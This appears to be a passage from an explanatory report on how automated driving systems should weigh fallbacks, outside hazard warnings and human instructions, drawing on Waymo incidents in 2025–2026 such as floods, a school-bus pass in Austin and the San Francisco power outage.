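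The risk to a stopped car depends on where it has stopped and what happens next, since water can rise around it and a truck can come over the crest behind it. The term "minimal risk condition" can obscure this because it suggests that a car standing still has reached the safest state available. The UN texts of 2026 instead use "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest and probably more accurate.

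### Choosing a fallback by looking ahead

The design by Aslam and colleagues gives a car several steps between normal driving and an emergency stop. If one perception model disagrees with the others, the system drops that model's output and continues with the rest. If a monitor detects an object unlike the training data, the system switches to the simpler geometric method. If these steps are not enough, the system resorts to a minimal-risk manoeuvre or a human operator. This should reduce needless stops, but each step takes time, and a car approaching deep water at 40 mph has only a few seconds.

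The car should check where its current plan leads, whatever fallback it chooses. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this idea in a highway simulator in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They gave a vehicle limited fuel and a route with required checkpoints and restricted areas, then introduced faulty commands. A faulty command might send the vehicle into a restricted area without bringing it close to a collision.

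Before the vehicle carries out each command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and checks whether the vehicle would collide, leave the road, enter a restricted area or become unable to finish its route. If any predicted step breaks a limit, the monitor rejects the command and substitutes a fallback command to follow the lane and slow down.

Tsai and Hariri compared the monitor with several others in 108 simulated runs each:

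| Monitor | Routes completed | Restricted-area violations | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks the route limits at the present moment only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Looks ahead, but only for driving dangers | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Looks ahead for driving dangers and route limits | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The margins of error on the percentages are seven to nine points, so the improvement in the last row is well beyond chance. The monitor that checked only the present moment intervened about 30 times per run, but the vehicle completed no more routes than it did without a monitor, mostly because the monitor acted too late. The full monitor intervened far less often and did much better. Looking ahead only for driving dangers made no difference to restricted-area violations, because entering a restricted area did not look like a crash.

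A flooded road resembles a restricted area in this respect. The San Antonio car could have passed every check for nearby vehicles and road edges while driving into the water. A monitor that treated the possibly impassable section as restricted would have rejected the car's plan to cross it, even at the reduced speed. The car would then have slowed down in order to stop or turn round.

In their simulation, Tsai and Hariri put the faults in the commands and gave their monitor the exact locations of the restricted areas. This leaves out the hardest part of the decision, because a real car first has to determine from an uncertain depth estimate whether the water ahead should count as a restricted area. Even with the exact locations, the simulated vehicle failed to complete its route in about a quarter of the runs.

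## Using warnings from infrastructure and other vehicles

A gauge at a low crossing can measure how deep the water is, which a car's own sensors can't do. A car that has just passed a crash beyond a bend can report it to the cars behind. These warnings are most valuable for unseen hazards, but some are false, late or about a different stretch of road. An ADS therefore needs a way to determine how much each warning should change its estimate of the danger.

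### How a warning changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest to use with odds. If a hazard has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). A warning multiplies those odds:

odds after = odds before × P(warning if there is a hazard) / P(warning if there is none)

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 stretches of road has a certain hazard. A roadside source reports 90% of the real hazards and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the clear stretches. Before any warning, the odds that a stretch has the hazard are 1 to 9,999. A warning multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, which raises them to 900 to 9,999, a probability of about 8%.

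This figure is low despite the source's accuracy because clear stretches vastly outnumber hazardous ones. Out of a million stretches, 100 have the hazard, and the source reports 90 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the rest, so only about one warning in 12 is real. That 8% chance is still above the 5% at which stopping made sense in the earlier fast-road example.

The starting estimate matters as much as the quality of the source. At a crossing that often floods, the chance of deep water during a thunderstorm might be 1 in 100 before any warning arrives. The same warning would then raise it to about 90%. Local history can help set the starting estimate. In San Antonio, a Waymo car became stranded earlier in the same month that floodwater carried another away, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).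 Waymo said it would re-evaluate how its cars respond to flood-prone areas and severe weather alerts.

A second, independent warning of the same quality would multiply the odds by 900 again and raise the estimate from 8% to about 99%. But if a phone app and a roadside unit both relay the same driver's report, the second message adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 8%. The software can distinguish these cases only if each message identifies the original source of its information.

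### When the car's own sensors detect nothing

As the car gets closer, its sensors provide evidence too. If they detect nothing, the odds should fall in proportion to the share of such hazards that the sensors would miss. (This ignores the sensors' own false alarms, which hardly affect the result.)

Suppose a vehicle receives a warning about a stalled truck on a straight road, and its sensors would detect 95% of such trucks. If they detect nothing, the odds that the truck is there are multiplied by 0.05, and the estimated probability drops from 8% to about 0.4%. If the warning is about clear ice and the sensors would detect only 5% of such patches, detecting nothing multiplies the odds by 0.95, and the estimate stays near 8%.

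When a car's sensors don't detect a hazard it has been warned about, that is evidence against the warning only if they could have detected the hazard. The sensors can't detect a truck beyond a crest until the car reaches the top, so an empty view on the way up is no reason to discount the warning. A planner that already keeps track of hidden areas could check whether the reported position is in view. A better view may not help the sensors much with ice or deep water.

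The absence of a warning from an outside source needs the same treatment. If the US National Weather Service had issued alerts for 90% of floods by the time cars met them, the absence of an alert would cut the odds of a flood by 90%. In a sudden downpour, alerts may have come in time for only 10% of floods, so their absence would cut the odds by only 10%. During the Atlanta flood of May 2026, a car got stuck before there was any alert. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that these alerts are "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring.

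Rain gauges might have provided an earlier sign of flooding. A weather station in Atlanta's Old Fourth Ward recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in the two hours from 3:50 p.m., according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Such a reading should raise the estimated chance of flooding on low-lying roads across the area, but it cannot confirm that any particular one is flooded, because a gauge doesn't measure the water on the street.

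In San Antonio, by contrast, flood warnings had been issued and the car itself detected the water. According to FOX Weather, automated gauges and storm reports also confirmed that water was rising rapidly in low-lying areas. Another warning would have made little difference unless the software used it in deciding whether to enter the water or stop.

### Where the warnings come from

V2X messages can travel in direct mode, where radios in vehicles and roadside units communicate without a phone network, or in network mode, through a mobile operator. RF Globalnet (2025) describes network mode as suitable for messages that are not urgent. Direct mode suits a warning that a car is braking hard round a corner, while either mode would do for a notice that a road will be closed all night.

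European standards define several kinds of message. A vehicle uses a *cooperative awareness message* to broadcast its own position and movement. A *collective perception message* lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected. With this second kind, an oncoming car that has a clear view of the child behind the parked van could send the child's position to a car whose view the van blocks. The oncoming car would need a transmitter for this, even though the child wouldn't.

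Road authorities also publish digital feeds of roadworks. The US format is the Work Zone Data Exchange. The US Department of Transportation says the format is meant to get data into vehicles to help both ADSs and human drivers. Such a feed suits closures planned in advance. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix, according to the company's recall report to NHTSA. The remedy included operational changes to identify planned work zones better, though the report does not mention public feeds.

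The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) has a project to test this approach. It proposes to generate standard data feeds for active freeway work zones and use them with a radio message that can carry lane-closure and reduced-speed warnings (Caltrans, 2026). The project aims to reduce crashes in which human-driven or automated vehicles intrude into work zones.

Operators can use weather services and gauges to decide where their fleets should drive, as well as to warn individual cars. Robotaxis can also provide warnings. In April 2026, Waymo and the navigation app Waze had a pilot in five metropolitan areas that used Waymo's sensor data to find potholes and report them to local agencies, according to the National Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Street Smarts*. Cars in a fleet could similarly warn each other about more urgent hazards, but only if at least one of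 them had recognised the hazard.

### How much of this exists in 2026

Work-zone feeds are the most developed of these sources in the United States. The national registry had 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). A more formal standard, Connected Work Zones, came out in 2025. Colorado was the first state to adopt it, and Massachusetts and Illinois have since published feeds that use it. The Volpe Center planned to publish specifications for incidents and weather events in autumn 2026. Until agencies adopt specifications like these, a car may get standard data about a planned lane closure but not about a flooded lane.

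The number of feeds is a poor measure of how complete or current each one is. The Volpe Center's staff use a dashboard to check for feeds that break the format or contain systematic errors. These checks should catch a broken feed but are less likely to catch a single closure listed on the wrong ramp.

Direct V2X is much less common. ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted final rules for the cellular version in November 2024. The rules took effect in February 2025. Almost a year later, the FCC certified the first hardware under them, a roadside unit from Kapsch TrafficCom (2026).

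One of the larger projects, in Greater Phoenix, combines direct radio with messages over the mobile network. It covers 750 intersections, according to its supplier OmniTrust (2026). When the government awarded the grant, Blackman (2024) reported that the project would connect 750 physical and virtual roadside units to only about 400 vehicles. The United States has an estimated 330,000 intersections with traffic lights, according to a Verizon white paper, so the Phoenix project covers about 0.2% of them.

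Downtown Atlanta became the country's first "Day One Deployment District" for cellular V2X in September 2025, according to *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"* (2025) from 5GAA, an industry association that promotes the technology. The May flood came eight months later. Even if every car had a suitable radio, roadside units couldn't warn of deep water unless something measured it and sent them the reading.

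Elsewhere, much of the deployment is still planned. According to MarketsandMarkets' *V2X Market worth $4.05 billion by 2035* (2026), India has draft rules that would require vehicle-to-vehicle equipment from October 2028, and Europe may begin mass deployment of 5G direct V2X between 2026 and 2029. The European dates are a forecast from a company that sells market research.

Partial deployment limits direct messages between vehicles more than it limits roadside warnings. If 10% of vehicles have a compatible radio, only 1% of vehicle pairs can exchange messages, because both vehicles need one, whereas a roadside unit can reach any equipped car. U.S. DOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* points out that the equipment also has to work across manufacturers and state borders. For now, an ADS will usually receive no V2X warning of a hazard, so it should treat the absence of a warning as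 almost no evidence that the road is clear.

### A cautious state between driving and stopping

Engineers also have to decide how a car may respond to a warning that could easily be wrong. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal (2026) of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* that warnings should be able to slow the car down but nothing more. Under their proposal, only the car's own sensors can trigger an emergency manoeuvre or a stop.

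The model has three states. In the default state, the car drives normally. In the cautious state, it drives more slowly and makes lateral manoeuvres, such as lane changes, only to avoid a collision. In the fallback state, it carries out the ADS's existing response to a confirmed hazard, such as handing over to the driver, a minimal-risk manoeuvre or emergency braking.

The rules for moving between states depend on two distances. The detection distance is how far ahead the onboard sensors can detect a hazard. The transition distance is the road the car needs to slow gently from its normal speed v₁ to its cautious speed v₂ at deceleration a:

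d = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a

For example, slowing from 90 to 60 km/h at 1.2 m/s² takes about 145 m. If the detection distance is 75 m, the rules work like this:

- The car enters the cautious state if a warning places a hazard between 75 and 220 m ahead and the sensors have not detected it.
- It returns to the default state if the reported hazard is 75 m away or less and the sensors still detect nothing.
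- It enters the fallback state from either of the others as soon as the sensors detect a hazard.

Hasan and colleagues then argue that a car with this extension is at least as safe as one without it. They consider five cases:

| Case | What the car does | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is real and the report is accurate | Slows before its sensors detect the hazard | Safer |
| There is no hazard | Slows, detects nothing and speeds up again | Slower, with no added collision risk |
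| The hazard is real but nobody reports it | Drives as it would without the extension | Equally safe |
| The hazard is nearer than reported | Has slowed only partly when it detects the hazard | Safer |
| The hazard is further away than reported | Starts to speed up before it detects the hazard | No worse |

They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, using an automated lane-keeping system for highways. A stationary hazard blocked the car's lane. In the setting with unreliable data, the hazard was 50 m closer than the warning indicated. They ran each setting ten times.

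| Setting | Speed when sensors detected the hazard | Time to collision | Average braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 86.5 km/h | 3.10 s | 3.31 m/s² |
| Accurate warning | 59.6 km/h | 4.50 s | 1.27 m/s² |
| Warning with a 50 m error | 71.5 km/h | 3.73 s | 1.96 m/s² |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to reach the hazard if it kept its speed. The sensors detected the hazard at about 75 m in every setting, so the whole improvement came from the car approaching more slowly. The accurate warning cut the required braking by 62%, and the inaccurate one by 41%. Hasan and colleagues put the limit of comfortable braking at 3 m/s², which the car without a warning exceeded for most of its approach.

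Even the unwarned car could stop without braking especially hard, so the warnings added margin and made the ride smoother but did not prevent a crash. The ten runs were nearly identical, which explains why their results varied so little. A real source would misplace some hazards by 5 m and others by 200 m, or put them on the wrong road.

### Where the safety argument is weak

Under the rule for returning to normal driving, the software concludes that the road is clear when its sensors detect no hazard. That is reasonable if the warning was about a stalled truck, which would be in plain view, but the conclusion will often be wrong for hazards the sensors can't perceive. For example, the software will treat a true report of ice as a false alarm.

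With the figures above, a car warned of an icy bridge would slow to 60 km/h, detect nothing from 75 m away and begin to speed up. If it accelerated at 1 m/s², it would reach the ice at about 74 km/h. That is still slower than the 90 km/h it would have been doing without the warning, so the result is consistent with the claim that the extension makes the car no less safe. But speeding up wastes most of the benefit of the warning, and the car is accelerating just as it loses grip.

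The same rule can cause a collision at a blind bend, and Hasan and colleagues give such bends as a reason for using outside data. Suppose a bend hides a stalled car until it is 30 m away. The warned car reaches the 75 m mark, detects nothing around the bend, and speeds up to about 69 km/h by the time the stalled car comes into view. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², it now needs about 36 m to stop. At 60 km/h, it would have needed about 28 m and stopped in time.

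Software could largely fix the problem at bends by calculating the detection distance from the current line of sight instead of using a fixed number. For ice, the software would need a list of the hazards the car's sensors can detect, and would have to keep the car in the cautious state until it had passed the reported stretch. The cautious state is inadequate for deep water because the car would still drive in, only more slowly. The car should be able to stop or turn back in response to a sufficiently reliable report that the road is impassable, even if its sensors never confirm the depth.

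Waymo's software made a comparable mistake, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. When passing traffic hid a police officer from one of its cars, the software no longer treated the officer's instruction to stop as in effect.

The argument about false alarms also needs testing in traffic. Hasan and colleagues say that a needless slowdown creates no risk of a rear-end collision because the braking is gentle, but gentle braking only reduces the risk. If a driver is following 25 m behind a car at 90 km/h and does not notice it slowing at 1.2 m/s², the two will collide after about 6.5 seconds. Distractions that long are uncommon, but 11 of every 12 warnings in the earlier example were false, so a large fleet would slow down needlessly many times.

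The simulation could not measure this risk, because it had a single lane, no other moving traffic and a real hazard in every run. It therefore tested two of the five cases, an accurate report and a hazard nearer than reported. Hasan and colleagues leave multi-lane traffic, delays and lost messages to later work.

There is good reason to be cautious about letting outside data control the car. Manufacturers have to demonstrate that their vehicles are safe, and *The outside world*, by the consulting firm msg, argues that relying on other people's sensors conflicts with this duty because the manufacturer can't vouch for the quality of the data. The objection is strong when an outside message would let a car drive faster or skip a check. It is weaker when the message only makes the car more careful, and weaker still for hazards that no onboard sensor will ever confirm. Hasan and colleagues suggest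 that later versions could let warnings control safety-critical functions, but say this would need a more detailed safety case.

### Location error, delay and expiry

A simple way to handle location error is to treat a warning as covering a stretch of road instead of a point. If the position could be wrong by 50 m either way, the car can start slowing 50 m earlier and stay slow for 50 m beyond the reported position. Driving the extra 100 m at 60 km/h instead of 90 adds about two seconds. A longer margin does not help with sideways error, which can put a closure in the wrong lane or a stalled truck on the opposite carriageway even if it is only a few metres. The message should therefore identify the road, direction and lane, and the car should apply the warning more widely if any of these are missing.

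Delay matters more when the hazard is moving. A two-second-old report of a parked truck is as accurate as a new one, but a wrong-way driver at 90 km/h gets 50 m closer in that time. Hasan and colleagues cite work by Thunberg, Segata and Vinel, who calculated how old messages can be before cooperative emergency braking is no longer feasible. A warning needs to include the time the sender observed the hazard, since a message that a server has just forwarded may contain an old observation.

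Warnings also have to expire, or cars will keep slowing down for debris that someone cleared hours ago. One approach is to lower the probability that the hazard is still there as time passes. If half of the remaining debris is gone every 20 minutes, for example, a report that started at 80% should fall to 10% after an hour. Floods do not follow this pattern, because the water can keep rising after the first report. A car should rely on a new gauge reading if there is one, and otherwise keep the warning for as long as the storm and its runoff could last.

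Roadworks are scheduled in advance, but crews start late, finish early or cancel. Cars that rely on the schedule alone will slow down where no one is working and may miss a closure that overruns. Connected equipment at the site can report when work is under way. According to the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025), adding this information to the standard feeds makes them more accurate by combining planned and active work zones.

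When a warning expires, the estimate should return to what it would have been without the warning, which may still be high in a storm. The DLR rules do not cover expiry. Taken literally, they would leave the car in the cautious state if someone withdrew the warning before the car reached the warned location, because the car can return to normal driving only while the warning is active.

### Forged and mistaken messages

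Anyone with a suitable transmitter could try to broadcast a false hazard warning, so V2X systems use digital signatures. The sender signs each message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature against a certificate from a trusted authority. OmniTrust says its Phoenix system uses the IEEE 1609.2 security standard and a credential management system, and restricts access to approved users.

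A valid signature shows that an approved device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the hazard exists. A faulty roadside unit, or one that an attacker has taken over, can still sign false messages. Hasan and colleagues leave this problem out by assuming that every message comes from a trusted source, though they allow for honest errors.

Cars can also compare messages with other evidence. If a unit reports a stalled truck in a lane that several cars have just driven through at full speed, the report is probably wrong. Hasan and colleagues describe a method by Allig and others that estimates how trustworthy each sender is, so that a receiver can leave doubtful objects out of its model of its surroundings. The method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets part of the evidence count as "unknown" instead of dividing all of it between "true" and "false".

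A fleet can measure a source's false-alarm rate by recording what its cars find at each reported location. This works for stalled trucks but much less well for ice, because a car that detects nothing and keeps its grip may have missed the patch. Past results also become a poor guide once an attacker starts forging warnings. If forgeries raised the false-alarm rate in the original example from 0.1% to 1%, the probability that a warning is correct would fall from 8% to about 0.9%. An attacker could also concentrate forgeries on the busiest road at the worst time.

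How much damage a forged warning could do depends on what a single message can make a car do. A broadcast that only slows cars from 90 to 60 km/h would mostly cause delays, but one that stops them might leave dozens of robotaxis standing in traffic. A car could therefore slow down for any signed warning, but stop only when an independent source confirms the hazard, when the road authority has declared the road closed, or when local conditions make the hazard likely.

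A forged all-clear could do more harm than a forged warning, because it might cancel a real warning. Software can limit that harm by never letting an outside message raise the speed above what the car's own sensors and rules would allow. The DLR design meets this condition.

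## Acting on instructions and answers from people

A vehicle can get a false all-clear from a person as well as from a radio. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave a wrong answer about the bus's signals.

A car could limit such mistakes by accepting a message that makes it more careful even on weak evidence, but requiring strong or independent evidence for one that makes it less careful. This rule would leave some cars blocking roads and make others easy targets for pranks.

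### Police officers and road workers

An officer at a crash or a worker at a lane closure can usually see the hazard. They may also know things no sensor could detect, such as that a crew is about to step into the lane. The law generally requires drivers to obey an officer directing traffic, even if the traffic light contradicts the officer.

Most of these instructions reach the car only through its sensors, as hand signals, cones, flares or the position of a patrol car. The software has to recognise that someone is directing traffic, work out which vehicles a gesture is meant for, and keep the instruction in memory if a truck blocks the view. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls concerned a failure at the last of these tasks.

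A car can't confirm that a person directing traffic is authorized to do so, because anyone can buy a reflective jacket and the car can't check a badge. An impostor who stops the car usually causes only a delay, though they might intend to rob a passenger. If an impostor waves the car into a junction, it could crash, so the car should still check for cross traffic before it follows a signal to go.

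On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers used a traffic break to slow vehicles on northbound Interstate 280 while they cleared debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all the vehicles behind them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video, filmed from the front row of traffic, in which a Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo fell back and stayed with the other traffic. The officers had not contacted Waymo, so the only instruction the car received was the position of their vehicles.

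The patrol cars may also have been the Waymo's only evidence of the debris. They were good evidence, because police seldom hold back freeway traffic without a reason. Under the asymmetric rule, the Waymo would have stayed behind them on that evidence alone, losing a few minutes, and would have passed only if an officer had clearly waved it through.

Misreading a police scene can be much more dangerous than this. Police1 also mentions a Waymo that drove through a Los Angeles standoff the previous December while officers held a suspect at gunpoint.

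### Remote assistance

Remote assistance staff can see only what the car sends them, mainly camera images. Their authority comes from the company, and at Waymo most of them can only advise. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that staff respond to specific requests rather than monitor cars continuously, and that the software can use or reject their advice.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for its 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. They worked in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed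 the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows how often cars need this help. Seven companies refused to give US Senator Edward J. Markey the figure, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without it, even a excellent accuracy rate would not show how many wrong answers cars receive. If staff answered 10,000 questions a day with 99.9% accuracy, ten answers a day would still be wrong.

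The senator's office also criticises the delay in the connection. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 35 mph covers about 4 m in 250 milliseconds, so advice about a moving pedestrian could be out of date. The delay matters much less when the car has already stopped. Waymo's figures leave out the time a person needs to look at the images and understand the question, which is probably longer.

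All seven companies told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. For example, Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

A car can reject a remote worker's bad advice when it can check the advice for itself. If the worker suggests a path through a parked truck, the lidar will show that the path is blocked. But a car often asks for help because it can't interpret something. If it can't tell whether a bus's lights mean "stop", it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

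An attacker who took over a worker's account could send bad advice to many cars. The damage would depend on what the account allows. Aurora's design does not let anyone steer or brake a truck remotely, while Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

### The Austin school-bus case

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no divider and a 35 mph limit. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

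According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a driver behind it also passed the bus. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

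The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the Waymo had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the bus's arms were still out when the Waymo left. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus. Strobing lights are also dark part of the time, so they can look switched off in a single image.

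The wording of the prompt may not have helped, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Nobody could tell from a "No" which part the agent doubted. A better prompt would have asked separately about the lights and the stop arms, and let the agent reply "can't tell".

The other drivers were a poor guide too, because cars passing a school bus are not evidence that passing is legal. Drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses about 39 million times a year, according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Other drivers are a better guide at floodwater, where cars getting through is evidence that the water is shallow.

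### The recall and the violations that followed

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier for a different school-bus failure, in which cars pulled away because they calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the first known case occurred on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall on December 10.

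Correcting the software's priorities would not necessarily protect against a wrong answer from a person. The recall report does not mention remote assistance. In the January case, the car stayed stopped until the answer arrived, so the corrected priority may have been working.

Waymo was also looking at how its cars recognise a bus's signals. It met the Austin school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

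The district reported five violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January, Austin had documented 23 violations in total and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. One of the Austin cases, on January 14, involved a bus on a special-needs route.

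The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo, responding to NHTSA's November 2026 query covering 2,895 vehicles, said it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

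The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused. The January 12 violation happened during those hours.

Stopping for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, would have been expensive. But the district's evidence was strong, and Waymo could have taken cheaper precautions. Koopman suggests it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

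### Applying the asymmetric rule

The agent's "No" made the car less careful, so under the asymmetric rule that answer alone would not have released the car. The car could have waited until the stop arms folded in, or asked a second agent who did not know the first one's answer. Either would probably have taken a minute or two. A "Yes" would have kept the car where it was, so the car could have accepted it at once, even from an agent who was guessing.

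Suppose the car had estimated an 80% chance that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. Using the earlier odds calculation, a "No" would still leave a chance of about 7.5%. That is higher than the 5% at which stopping made sense in the fast-road example, and here the car could hit a child. A second, independent "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.2%, but if both agents looked at the same blurred image, the second answer would lower it much less.

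The rule follows from the unequal costs of the two kinds of mistake:

| Message | If it is true and the car ignores it | If it is false and the car obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer signals "stop" | The car may hit someone or drive into a police scene | The car loses time, or an impostor traps a passenger |
| A remote agent answers that a school bus's signals are off | The car waits until the bus leaves | The car may hit a child |
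| A passenger reports a work zone | The car may hit a worker | The car slows down needlessly |
| A cone stands in the lane | The car may enter a closed area | The car waits or takes a detour because of a prank |

Following some instructions reduces one danger but increases another. For example, a firefighter might tell a stopped car to reverse because it is blocking a fire engine. If the car waited for confirmation from another source, it would keep blocking the engine, but if it reversed without checking, it might back over a hose or a person. The car should accept the firefighter's instruction without further confirmation, but still use its sensors to check the ground behind it.

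An officer who waves cars through a red light is a similar case. The officer's presence in the junction is strong evidence in itself, so the car should not also need approval from remote staff. It should still brake if another vehicle is about to hit it.

The rule would not have prevented the violations that led to the recall, because nobody had told those cars to go. Developers could extend the rule to cover the software's own reasons for moving. A car that had stopped for a bus's flashing red lights would then need direct evidence that the lights were off before it moved, even if its software calculated that it was in the bus's way.

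### Passengers and bystanders

A passenger can see the road and may recognise a problem before the company does. But passengers have little control over a robotaxi. They can try to contact staff or ask to end the trip, but the software still has to find somewhere to stop.

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, the car had trouble where the freeway lanes merged before a work zone. The couple expected it to pull over, but it accelerated down the construction lane for about 20 seconds, despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

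Slade said the car was going 70 mph and no one was picking up. A Waymo representative spoke to them only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

At 70 mph, a car covers more than 600 m in 20 seconds, so a call to staff could have come too late even if someone had answered promptly. Sending a request to stop straight to the driving software would be faster. Under the asymmetric rule, the car would treat the request as evidence of danger, slow down at once and look for a safe place to stop.

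An automated vehicle should not brake to a halt in a fast lane just because a passenger is frightened, since the passenger may be mistaken or drunk. If a passenger who is late for a flight insists that the road is clear, the vehicle should give that claim almost no weight.

Bystanders may see a fallen wire or a child that the car has not detected. They have no official authority, and they can usually alert the car only by shouting, waving or stepping into the road. Software can't easily distinguish a warning from a greeting or an attempt to hail a taxi, but slowing down for a few seconds does little harm in any of these cases.

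Pranksters and protesters can exploit a car that responds to weak evidence. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Designers can reduce this disruption by limiting how long a car stays stopped on weak evidence before a remote worker looks at the scene. The worker can quickly recognise that a cone on the hood does not mark a closed road.

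A needless stop can be serious if it ties up emergency crews. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. First responders had intervened in at least six similar incidents.

### The San Francisco power outage

Asking a person to confirm before the car moves is a simple way to apply the asymmetric rule, but it can fail when many cars send requests at once. On December 20, 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city.

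Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation before crossing. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

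Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

A small staff shortage can cause long delays. If 20 agents each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published the real ones.

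The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may need to release particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. Smith adds that if the outage had also cut off wireless communication, no remote help would have reached the cars.

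Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help has reached a minimal risk condition. He argues that if it stops there in a way that a human driver would not, the system might belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4. Whatever its level, a car should pull over while it still can if the wait is likely to be long. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves.

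Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is compatible with the asymmetric rule, because a confirmed outage is independent evidence of why a signal is dark. One reliable report could replace thousands of separate questions. But police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, so cars that receive this information still have to check for an officer.

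### Emergency calls and geofencing orders in California

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on April 28, 2026. The emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

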